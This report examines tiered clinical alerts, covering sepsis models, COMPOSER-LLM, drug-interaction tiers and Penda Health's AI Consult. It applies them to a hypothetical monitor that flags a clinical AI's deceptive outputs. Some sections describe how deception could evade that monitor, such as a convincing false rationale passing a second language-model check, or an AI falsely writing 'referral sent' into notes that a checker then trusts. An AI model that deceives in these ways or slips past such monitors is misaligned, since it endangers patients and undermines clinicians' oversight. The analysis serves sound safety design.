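Doctors had also started treating most of the patients the model correctly flagged. Only 183 of these 843 patients had not received antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged hospitalizations to find one such patient.

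### What another threshold could have changed

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic blamed the threshold. The company said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wanted to assess many patients, while doctors and nurses on the ward would need a higher one. This is close to an argument for graded alerts, with a different group of staff responding at each level.

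The next table gives estimated results for other thresholds. The estimates assume that the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.63. At the tested threshold, the estimated sensitivity is 32%, close to the 33% that Wong and colleagues found.

| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Hospitalizations flagged | Positive predictive value |
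|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 12% | 5% | 15% |
| 17% (about the tested threshold) | 32% | 18% | 12% |
| 65% | 80% | 66% | 8% |

A higher threshold would have reduced the number of alerts, as Epic said, but even at the strictest threshold in the table, more than four in five alerts are false and the system misses 97% of sepsis cases. To find 80% of the cases, the hospital would have had to flag two-thirds of all hospitalizations.

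A second threshold would not have helped much either. If the 5% threshold triggered a high alert and the 17% threshold a medium one, about 15% of high alerts and about 10% of medium alerts would be true. With so small a difference, a hospital could hardly justify an emergency response to high alerts and a routine response to medium ones.

The model's weakness came partly from its training. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says Epic defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise. The first version also used antibiotics as a predictor, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. A deception monitor trained on outputs that staff had corrected could similarly learn to find the deceptions that people already notice.

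Repeated alerts accounted for some of the workload. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reports that if staff reassessed a patient every time the score exceeded 6, they would make 109 assessments for each patient who developed sepsis in the next four hours.

The threshold can also become unsuitable when the patients change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many alerts. The new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, but even accurate alerts can disrupt care when a hospital is short of staff and beds.

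### A better model with the same kind of flag

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses a different statistical method and can be retrained on a hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. The study compared the two versions at the thresholds where each detected 60% of sepsis cases. The positive predictive value was 7–14% for the first version and 13–26% for the second. Because sensitivity was the same, the improvement must have come from the model, not the choice of threshold.

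The threshold that gave 60% sensitivity differed widely between the health systems.

| Health system | Score needed for 60% sensitivity | False-positive rate | Share of visits with sepsis | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 17% | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 12% | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 6% | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 4% | 1.8% | 20% |

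A score of 25 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three. MetroHealth had the lowest false-positive rate, but a smaller share of its alerts were true than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. Even with the same monitor, a hospital that copied another's deception threshold could alert at the wrong scores and misjudge what share of its alerts would be true.

These results leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores at that stage. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, sensitivity there falls from 60% to about 42%.

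A high AUROC can also reflect how easy most cases are. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version during 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing staff the scores (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and few of those patients had sepsis. Similarly, thousands of appointment letters could make a deception monitor look accurate even if it performed poorly on diagnostic summaries.

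The results also depended on the definition of sepsis. With the same scores for the same visits, the AUROC was 0.85 under a definition designed for public health surveillance and 0.94 under one based on hospital quality reporting. A hospital's written rule for labelling deception could affect a monitor's results just as much.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that the model performed much better when evaluated by hospitalization than by individual prediction. They studied 31,951 hospitalizations in the Tufts Medicine system, using the second version of the model without local retraining and a threshold of 25. When they judged each hospitalization by its highest relevant score, 14.5% of flagged hospitalizations involved sepsis and the AUROC was 0.86. Judged hour by hour, 4% of positive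 predictions preceded sepsis within eight hours, and the AUROC was 0.62.

The AUROC fell further, to 0.53, when each alert muted any others for the next eight hours. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that an early false alert often suppressed a later one that staff needed. If a hospital muted deception alerts for a patient after a clinician dismissed one, it could miss the AI falsely reporting "referral sent" later the same day.

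### How COMPOSER-LLM uses the middle band

COMPOSER-LLM is built on COMPOSER, a neural network that estimates the risk of sepsis in the next four hours. COMPOSER uses vital signs, laboratory results, medications and other structured data, but not clinical notes. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) added a language model to read the notes of patients with uncertain scores.

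| COMPOSER score | What the system does | What a nurse would see |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.75 | Sends an alert | An alert |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | Checks the notes | An alert or nothing |
| Below 0.5 | Nothing | Nothing |

Suppose a patient scores 0.6 because a bleeding ulcer has caused a fast pulse and low blood pressure. The system searches the notes written since admission and gives the most relevant passages to Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model that runs in the hospital's own cloud. For each of about 50 signs, such as fever or vomiting blood, Mixtral answers yes or no with a short justification. It does this three times, and the system uses the majority answer.

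A separate calculator then uses these answers to rank 19 conditions by likelihood, including severe sepsis and illnesses that can resemble it, such as bleeding in the gut, heart failure and pancreatitis. An alert goes out only if severe sepsis is among the top five and Mixtral has found a suspected bacterial infection in the notes. The notes for the patient with the ulcer mention vomited blood but no suspected infection, so the nurse gets no alert.

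The table shows the results for patients treated between October and December 2023, with those from a live test in May and June 2024 in brackets. The live test ran in two emergency departments without showing alerts to staff.

| System | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | False alarms per patient-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone, with one threshold at 0.6 | 72.9% (70.8%) | 22.6% (25.1%) | 0.037 (0.034) |
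| COMPOSER-LLM | 72.1% (70.8%) | 52.9% (58.2%) | 0.0087 (0.0086) |
| COMPOSER-LLM without the ranking of other illnesses | 72.1% (70.5%) | 31.9% (36.3%) | 0.021 (0.020) |
| Mixtral asked directly whether the patient has sepsis | 34.4% | 35.1% | Not reported |

With 20 such patients, a rate of 0.037 false alarms per patient-hour would mean about 18 false alarms a day, and a rate of 0.0087 would mean about four. The live test included 139 patients with sepsis, and COMPOSER and COMPOSER-LLM each detected about 98 of them. The published rates imply about 290 false alarms from COMPOSER alone and 70 from COMPOSER-LLM.

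The middle band filtered out false alarms and also detected sepsis cases that the upper threshold alone would have missed. In all three versions with a language model, a score above 0.75 triggered an alert whatever the notes contained. The version that asked Mixtral directly detected 34.4% of sepsis cases, so the top band alone cannot have detected more than that. With only the upper threshold, COMPOSER-LLM would therefore have missed at least half of the sepsis patients it correctly flagged.

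Checking the middle band also let the team lower the bottom threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 without adding false alarms. The language model ran only about ten times a day, which kept computing costs down.

### How much of the improvement is real

Shashikumar and colleagues count true and false alerts by different rules. An alert for a patient with sepsis counts as true if severe sepsis is among the five most likely conditions, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counts as false only if severe sepsis is ranked first. If severe sepsis is ranked third for a patient without sepsis, that patient could therefore trigger an alert that does not count as false.

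This inflates the 52.9%. The version without the ranking has no such lists, so this problem probably does not affect it. Its positive predictive value in the live test was 36.3%, compared with 25.1% for COMPOSER alone, a smaller but still useful improvement. The ranking may well have improved accuracy further, but because the rules were uneven, the published figures do not show by how much.

The study also includes only patients whose score exceeded 0.5 at least once. Patients with sepsis who never reached that score do not count as missed, so sensitivity among all patients would be lower. About 17% of the patients in the retrospective group had sepsis, far more than in the Epic studies. Shashikumar and colleagues compare their model's predictive value of 52.9% with 12% for the first Epic model, but much of that difference could come from the selection of patients.

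This is also not a pure comparison of one threshold with two, because COMPOSER-LLM uses notes that COMPOSER does not use. A system that read every patient's notes might do even better, but it would have to process more of them. The second threshold mainly determined which patients' notes were worth reading.

Two physicians reviewed the records of 50 patients with false alerts and agreed that 31 (62%) had a suspected bacterial infection at the time of the alert. Shashikumar and colleagues argue that most of these patients would have benefited from the alert. But both reviewers were members of the research team, and a suspected infection is weaker evidence than the confirmed infections that the paper's abstract mentions.

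In 18 of the 50 cases, neither physician found a suspicion of infection. Some of those alerts may have come from scores above 0.75, which triggered an alert even without a suspicion of infection. For any alert from the middle band, Mixtral must have flagged a suspicion that neither physician found in the record. The review did not separate the two groups, so it can't show how often the second check was wrong.

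Nurses saw no alerts during the live test, so it shows only that the system can work with incomplete notes and current data. An earlier deployment of COMPOSER alone in the same departments coincided with a 17% relative fall in hospital deaths from sepsis. The version with a language model has no such result yet.

### The same design for general deterioration

DETERIO-LLM applies the idea to patients whose condition may worsen for any reason. A conventional model scores every patient, and a language model reads the notes only when the score is borderline. *Data for: DETERIO-LLM* (Ghanbari, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that this second check removed 46.5% of the false alerts among borderline cases, with similar sensitivity. The results cover 1,000 past inpatients, 4.6% of whom deteriorated.

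The positive predictive value was 30.6%, which Ghanbari and colleagues describe as better than that of eCART, the commercial deterioration score. Their published rates imply 72 alerts, 22 true and 50 false, while the system missed 24 of the 46 patients who deteriorated. With so few cases, a few different decisions by the language model would noticeably change the result. Joseph Ahn and Shamim Nemati worked on both DETERIO-LLM and COMPOSER-LLM, and both studies used patients from UCSD, so the design still needs testing elsewhere.

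### A second check for deception alerts

A hospital could sort deception scores into three bands but show staff only one kind of alert. High scores would trigger the alert immediately, and middle scores would go to an automated check. Staff would not have to remember what "medium" means, and the word "low", which might reassure them too much, would not appear in any document.

The benefit depends on whether the second check makes the same mistakes as the monitor. In the first section's example, the medium band contained six deceptive outputs and 180 honest ones a day. The table adds invented results for two checks, each of which detects five of the six deceptive outputs.

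| Second check | Deceptive outputs sent to staff | Honest outputs sent to staff | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 180 | 3% |
| Wrongly flags 10% of the honest outputs | 5 | 18 | 22% |
| Wrongly flags 60% of the honest outputs | 5 | 108 | 4% |

The third row could describe a check that performs well on ordinary documents. The 180 honest outputs are in the medium band because something in them raised the monitor's score, such as a psychiatric note's discussion of a patient's lies. If the same content misleads the language model, its error rate will be much higher on these outputs than in a general test. A hospital should measure the check's accuracy on honest outputs from the medium band.

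It is more dangerous for the monitor and the language model to miss the same deception than to raise the same false alarm. A well-written but false rationale might get a middle score from the monitor and then pass the language model's check. The output would then enter the record as if it were sound, although a person would have reviewed it if there had been no second check. Running the same language model three times, as COMPOSER-LLM does, reduces random errors but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

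COMPOSER-LLM's second check used new evidence, because the notes contained facts missing from the structured data. A language model that only rereads a suspicious output has no new evidence. If the clinical AI system falsely writes "referral sent" in a patient's notes, a checker that searches those notes could conclude that the referral was sent. The check has to use records that the clinical AI system cannot write to, such as the referral log or the scheduling system.

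How the hospital phrases the question may matter too. When Shashikumar and colleagues asked Mixtral directly whether a patient had sepsis, the system missed nearly two-thirds of the cases. It did much better when Mixtral looked for specific signs and a calculator combined them. Mixtral is an old model, and a current one might handle the direct question better. Still, a hospital could try dividing the work the same way, with a language model listing every action an output claims to have completed and ordinary software looking up each one.

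That approach would work less well for false reasoning, because no log records why a model reached its answer. The automated check could rerun the question without the suspect cue, but an unchanged answer would not prove that the explanation was honest. For these outputs, a hospital might let the second check raise an alert but not cancel one.

An automated check also takes time, and the hospital has to decide what happens to the output in the meantime. COMPOSER-LLM cannot check a middle score until a clinical note exists, which could delay an alert. Similarly, if a check depended on a referral log that updates overnight, a note written in the morning could not be checked until the log updated. A doctor could rely on that note all day unless the hospital held it until the check finished.

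## Drug-interaction alerts graded by severity

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the hospital's software usually checks it against the patient's other drugs and shows an alert if it is known to interact with any of them. Some hospitals sort these alerts into tiers by severity and display each tier differently. Staff can therefore see how severe each alert is, whereas COMPOSER-LLM hides its middle band from them. The software also logs what doctors do after each alert.

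### What each tier does on screen

The most direct comparison of graded and ungraded alerts is *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009). It covers a year of alerts for adult inpatients at two US academic hospitals that used the same service to check for interactions. One hospital interrupted the doctor for every interaction. The other interrupted only for severe and moderate interactions, and showed the mildest as notices that required no decision. An alert counted as accepted if the doctor changed the order to avoid the interaction.

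| Severity | Display at the tiered hospital | Accepted at the tiered hospital | Accepted at the untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most severe | Hard stop: the software refuses to order both drugs together | 100% | 34% |
| Moderate | Interruption: the doctor drops one drug or selects a reason for keeping both | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate doesn't measure the doctors' judgement, because they cannot override a hard stop. The moderate alerts are more informative. They interrupted doctors at both hospitals, but doctors at the tiered hospital accepted them nearly three times as often. A slide of the same results, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, suggests that these doctors were less fatigued because they were interrupted less. If so, they accepted more of the moderate alerts because the mildest ones no longer interrupted them.

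Hard stops were probably rare at the tiered hospital, because clinicians there accepted 29% of all alerts, the same share as for moderate alerts alone. If the overall figure covers only the alerts that interrupted, at most about one in 70 of those alerts was a hard stop.

Doctors at the untiered hospital distinguished between severe and moderate interactions without help from the display, but they still overrode two-thirds of the alerts about the most dangerous combinations.

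### Two hospitals and no randomization

The study compared one hospital that tiered its alerts with one that didn't. The hospitals also had different doctors, patients and ordering software, and any of these could have affected acceptance. With 71,350 alerts, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but we can't conclude that tiering caused it from a comparison of only two hospitals.

A later before-and-after comparison at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston covered the opposite change. Until May 2015, the hospital's outpatient software had three alert tiers: a hard stop, an interruption and a passive notice. The Epic system that replaced it kept three tiers, but they differed only in colour, icon and label. Every alert interrupted the doctor, who could override any of them.

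| | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupting interaction alerts per 100 orders | about 2 | about 11 |
| Most severe alerts accepted | 100% | 8.4% |
| Moderate alerts accepted | 29.3% | 7.5% |

The new system also used a longer list of interactions, but acceptance fell even for the same pairs of drugs. For the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with warfarin, it dropped from 31.7% to 17.9%. Other changes may have contributed. The old software showed an alert as soon as a doctor chose a drug, while the new one showed alerts only when the doctor signed the orders, and the doctor could then dismiss them all with a single click.

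In March 2016 the hospital turned off the mildest tier, which halved the number of interaction alerts. Acceptance of the most severe alerts rose from 9.1% to 12.7%, and of moderate ones from 6.9% to 9.2%. The reduction recovered little of the acceptance the hospital had lost. If a hospital shows the same pop-up for low, medium and high deception alerts and changes only the colour, grading them is unlikely to help much.

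### Override rates and alert fatigue

Doctors often override alerts even when the software grades an interaction as very severe. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 such alerts between 2019 and 2021. One pairing of two types of blood thinner accounted for about half of them. Some false alerts occurred because the software looked for interacting drugs over too long a period, so a patient who switched from one drug to another could trigger an alert without taking both at the same time.

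A doctor who overrides an alert may still follow its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%) as recommended. These cases count as overrides in the log even if the doctors then followed the recommendation, and the log can't show whether they did.

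Many overrides are also correct. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in 11 justified action before the patient's next regular visit. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, doctors in intensive care override about 90% of interaction alerts, and 84% of those overrides appear appropriate. If both figures held in the same unit, doctors would accept 10 of every 100 alerts, rightly override about 76 and wrongly override about 14, which is more than they accepted.

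*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that frequent false alerts can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit, including true ones. The imaginary hospital's medium deception alerts would carry this risk, because only one in 31 was true.

Rating alerts by severity may not stop prescribers from habitually overriding them. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes outpatient prescribers who were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than milder ones. They were also likely to override an alert if the patient had taken the drug before.

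### A hospital with three levels of response

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The hospital's software checks prescriptions for many kinds of problem, such as a wrong dose or a drug that does not suit the diagnosis, and assigns each problem to one of three levels.

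| Level | What the doctor must do | Prescriptions flagged in 2024 | Not issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The steep rise partly reflects the software's rules, which let doctors ignore a reminder but not a mandatory alert. Tang and colleagues left the levels out of their statistical model for this reason. The kind of problem also mattered, as doctors withdrew 68% of prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency but under 2% of those flagged because the drug did not suit the diagnosis. The study had no period or ward in which all alerts looked alike, so it cannot show how much the grading itself achieved.

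A middle level can fail to get a second opinion. When a pharmacist was online, the software sent them the doctor's reason for keeping a prescription, but it issued the prescription if they did not respond within 30 seconds. Pharmacists were involved in only 1,384 of the 123,914 flagged cases, and in about one in five of those they did not respond in time. A hospital that holds a deceptive output for review has to decide what happens when nobody responds, and releasing the output automatically would defeat the purpose of the hold.

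### Evidence from randomized trials

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts of all kinds. Alerts were found to improve prescribing in 50 of the 56 studies without randomization, but in only eight of the 13 randomized trials. The other five trials found no significant effect. Weaker study designs may therefore make alerts look more useful than they are, which is another reason for caution about the two-hospital comparison. Most of the studies also failed to meet the review's quality criteria.

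One of the trials tested an alert, almost a hard stop, that discouraged doctors from ordering warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that interacts with it. The alert changed prescribing, but the researchers ended the trial early because some patients got a necessary antibiotic late and others stopped warfarin by mistake. Bell and colleagues say that these problems did not lead to a harmful outcome. A hold on AI outputs carries the same danger, so staff need a quick way to release an honest output that a patient needs.

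The best trial evidence supports showing fewer alerts rather than grading them. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes a planned trial in which intensive care units would switch to tailored alerts at different times, in random order. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that in a trial with 9,887 patients, doctors saw only alerts highly relevant to intensive care. Patients received 12–14% fewer high-risk drug combinations and spent less time in intensive care.

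This amounts to a binary flag with a well-chosen threshold. The trial did not test whether a passive tier for the other interactions would have helped or hindered. Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, conclude that tiered alerts are feasible in single hospitals but have not been evaluated more widely.

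### Priority by harm and time

A hospital that wants levels still needs a rule for assigning them. The international standard for alarms on medical equipment, IEC 60601-1-8, has three priorities, and the International Electrotechnical Commission reaffirmed in an amendment (IEC, 2020) that risk management must determine them. The standard's guidance, reproduced in *Subclause 6.1.2* by the consultancy Har-El, bases priority mainly on how severe the harm would be and how quickly it would occur if nobody corrected the problem.

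The guidance classifies harm by how soon it is likely to occur. Harm is "immediate" if likely within seconds to several minutes, as when the heart stops, "prompt" if likely within several to many minutes, as with low blood pressure, and "delayed" if likely within many minutes to hours, as when a feeding pump fails. Manufacturers should choose the lowest priority that the risk allows. High priority is for the few problems that need a response within seconds to a couple of minutes, and many types of equipment have no such problems.

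The size of the signal does not set the priority, so a deception score of 0.95 would not justify a high-level alert if the false claim could do little damage. Under the guidance, manufacturers should also consider how reliably an alarm identifies the problem. A hospital could therefore use the score to decide whether to alert at all, and use the harm rating and the time available to choose the level.

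*When is an Alarm not an Alarm*, which discusses a draft of the 2020 amendment, explains the priorities by how they affect a clinician's work. A high-priority alarm interrupts the current task, a medium one requires a change of plan, and a low one requires planning for later. Even a low-priority alarm therefore requires the clinician to plan, whereas a log entry may never reach anyone who can act.

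The standard's time limits do not suit documents. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin may take days to cause a bleed, so even the false interaction check would not qualify for high priority. A more useful limit is how long staff have to correct the output before someone relies on it. The table applies that limit to three deceptive outputs. The scores and details in the table are invented.

| Output | Deception score | Possible harm | Time to correct it | Priority |
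|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication summary that falsely says "interactions checked" for warfarin and ibuprofen | 0.55 | Serious bleed | Under an hour, before the next dose | High |
| Discharge letter that attributes an asthma diagnosis to test results, when the system copied it from the referral | 0.75 | The family doctor may overlook heart failure | A few days, before the follow-up appointment | Medium |
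| Message confirming a reminder for a routine blood pressure check that the system never set | 0.95 | Late change of treatment | Six months | Low |

The deception score alone would put these outputs in the opposite order. Priority also depends on the details of each case. If the missing reminder were for a repeat scan of a suspicious lung nodule, the possible harm would be severe enough to justify a medium alert, even with months left to act.

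The guidance also recommends automatic protection where harm could develop too quickly for an operator to respond. If a nurse might give the ibuprofen before a pharmacist sees the alert, the software should hold the medication summary. Before the doctor sends the discharge letter, a pop-up could prompt them to confirm the test results. The missing reminder can go on a clerk's task list with a date, without interrupting anyone.

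### The costs of several levels

Each level needs rules, and rules can fail or go out of date. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert reminding doctors to verify patients' home medicines. It fired when doctors opened the list before pharmacists had finished their part. If a hospital used a separate deception monitor for each of claimed abilities, false reasoning and sycophancy, three levels would require two thresholds per monitor, or six in total, compared with three for on/off alerts. The hospital would have to recheck all six whenever the AI system changed.

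A single rule can change the results for a whole alert scheme. In April 2024, pharmacists at the Shanghai hospital revised the children's dose limits for a nasal spray. Flagged prescriptions for the spray rose from no more than four a month to 3,022 in May, and the share of all flagged prescriptions that doctors withdrew rose from 22% in March to 40% in May. Over the year, doctors withdrew about 85% of the flagged spray prescriptions. If they withdrew the same share in May, they withdrew about 24% of the other flagged prescriptions that month, barely above the March rate. Hospitals should therefore track deception alerts by type as well as by level, because a new rule could otherwise look like a general improvement.

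Experts also disagree about which level an alert belongs in. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compares how drug databases rated the same 130 prescriptions. One database listed 343 major interactions and another only 64. If "major" triggered a hard stop, the first database would produce about five times as many hard stops as the second. In *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels* (Parke, Santiago and colleagues, 2015), an expert panel lowered the severity of 99 of a medical center's 201 most frequent interaction alerts. Clinicians often disagree about how harmful AI errors are, so a hospital would need to name someone to settle disputes about deception alerts and record the reasons.

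Staff may not read alerts at the lowest level. In Shanghai, reminders made up 42% of the flagged prescriptions but only about 1% of those that doctors withdrew. Still, all four studies of passive notices in the review by Bell and colleagues found some benefit, though none was a randomized trial. An unread notice can do harm if its existence leads staff to believe that someone is dealing with the problem. Har-El's *A.1 General guidance* lists reduced vigilance among the hazards that alarm systems can create. A hospital could count how many of its low-level deception alerts lead to a correction before the deadline, and stop showing any type that almost never does.

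## Green, yellow and red alerts from a language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to read the clinician's notes during a visit and respond with a green, yellow or red alert. The model writes each alert and chooses its level, whereas drug-interaction software takes its alerts from a fixed list.

### What each colour requires

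Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship and often works without a doctor. In the first version of AI Consult, introduced in early 2024, clinicians pressed a button to ask for advice. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, but that clinicians often skipped it when a case looked familiar. If a deception monitor also ran only on request, staff would be least likely to check the outputs that looked most credible.

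The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in a key field, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medications, and moves on, it sends the record to OpenAI's GPT-4o (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

| Colour | Meaning | On screen | What the clinician must do |
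|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A checkmark | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell | Nothing, though clicking the bell opens the advice |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up | View and acknowledge it before continuing |

Clinicians can leave a plan unchanged even after a red alert, but in one case a clinician who had prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a toddler with uncomplicated diarrhoea removed the prescription after getting one. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a yellow alert triggered by the fast pulse of a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, listened to his heart, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who diagnosed a heart defect.

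Penda reserves red for a high probability or a high severity of harm. Korom and colleagues infer from this that red alerts are likely to be true, but that follows only for alerts that are red because harm is probable. An unlikely but deadly problem would also be red, and most alerts about such problems could be false.

### Adjusting the prompts and triggers

Penda first had the model check the record when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the check to the moment the clinician leaves a field in the record. In testing, acknowledging a red alert counted as leaving the field the clinician was still typing in, which triggered another check of the unfinished notes and sometimes another red alert. Engineers changed the trigger to ignore acknowledgements.

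GPT-4o assigns colours using definitions and examples in its prompt rather than a numerical score, so Penda changed the thresholds by rewriting the prompt. The team added examples to make missing vital signs trigger a red alert. It also made the rule for incomplete patient histories more lenient, because the model's objections were reasonable but too frequent for busy clinicians to act on. Later changes stopped the model from recommending tests that the clinics did not offer.

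A numerical deception score would be easier to adjust. A hospital could store a month of scores and calculate how many alerts any threshold would have produced, whereas it has to run each new wording of a prompt on the records again.

The first design had only red pop-ups. Penda added yellow alerts for less serious problems. It also added the green checkmark, because clinicians who saw nothing kept waiting in case an alert was coming. Showing nothing for outputs with low deception scores could cause the same waiting. A neutral message such as "check finished" would end the wait without suggesting that the output is safe.

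Some faults appeared only in real use. When many clinicians used the system at once, responses arrived too late to help. Penda found this by watching clinicians at every clinic and then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

### Fewer errors, but no clear change for patients

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits, although the visits in their two groups add up to 39,579. For the other clinicians, the model ran in the background and logged its responses without displaying them.

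A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. The table gives the results for March and April, after a first month in which clinicians got used to the tool. The error rates are calculated from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Relative reduction | Error rate without AI Consult | Error rate with AI Consult |
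|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 16% | about 35% | about 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | about 57% | about 49% |

The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (κ = 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment). They also saw only the notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect more thorough notes rather than better care.

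In follow-up calls about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer.

OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse and report it, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, and others worked for Penda. The random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much these ties could have affected the results, and the team published its analysis code. But OpenAI was helping to evaluate a product built on its own model, so later work by other researchers is especially valuable.

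### How well the colours matched the errors

Korom and colleagues also compared the physicians' ratings with the last colour the model gave each part of a visit, whether or not the clinician saw it.

| Part of the visit | Error rate after red | After yellow | After green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
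| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours were in the right order for history, diagnosis and treatment, but they gave no useful information about investigations. A green checkmark is also weak reassurance, since the physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended in green.

A red alert was not much stronger evidence than a yellow one. For treatment, its likelihood ratio was about 1.8 times that of yellow, while a high NEWS total has about four times the likelihood ratio of a medium one. The colours would look less informative than they are if the physicians disagreed with each other or if clinicians rightly left a mistaken red alert unresolved.

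Most red alerts about treatment were true, mainly because treatment errors were so common. A red alert had a likelihood ratio of only about 2. At the imaginary hospital, a high alert with that ratio would be right about 0.4% of the time.

### Red alerts left unresolved

Penda tracked how often clinicians acted on red alerts using the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response in any category was red. At the start, this rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing the alerts made little difference. One infant with low oxygen levels died after the model produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. Red alerts did not appear reliably at that stage, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

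In March, Penda began actively encouraging clinicians. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others and discussed cases in which a red alert had improved care. Managers sent each clinician their own left-in-red rate and how it compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among the others. It rose again towards the end among the least responsive clinicians.

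Clinicians also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the first response in at least one category was red fell from 45% to 35% with AI Consult, and stayed at 45–50% without it. Even 35% is a lot of interruptions for a tool that OpenAI describes as activating only when there might be an error. Clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it.

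In the first month, before the coaching, treatment errors were 4% lower with AI Consult and diagnostic errors were 6% lower, but both differences could be due to chance. The larger reductions in March and April suggest that the coaching helped. However, Penda had also spent the first month fixing slow responses and revising the prompts, so the study cannot separate the effect of coaching from that of a better tool.

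A target such as the left-in-red rate has a drawback, because a clinician may be able to clear a red alert by adding a sentence to the notes without changing the treatment. Ranking clinicians by such a rate would also be unfair for deception alerts, because the clinicians did not write the outputs.

### The randomized trial

A trial with no OpenAI authors began four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Some of the researchers worked for Penda.

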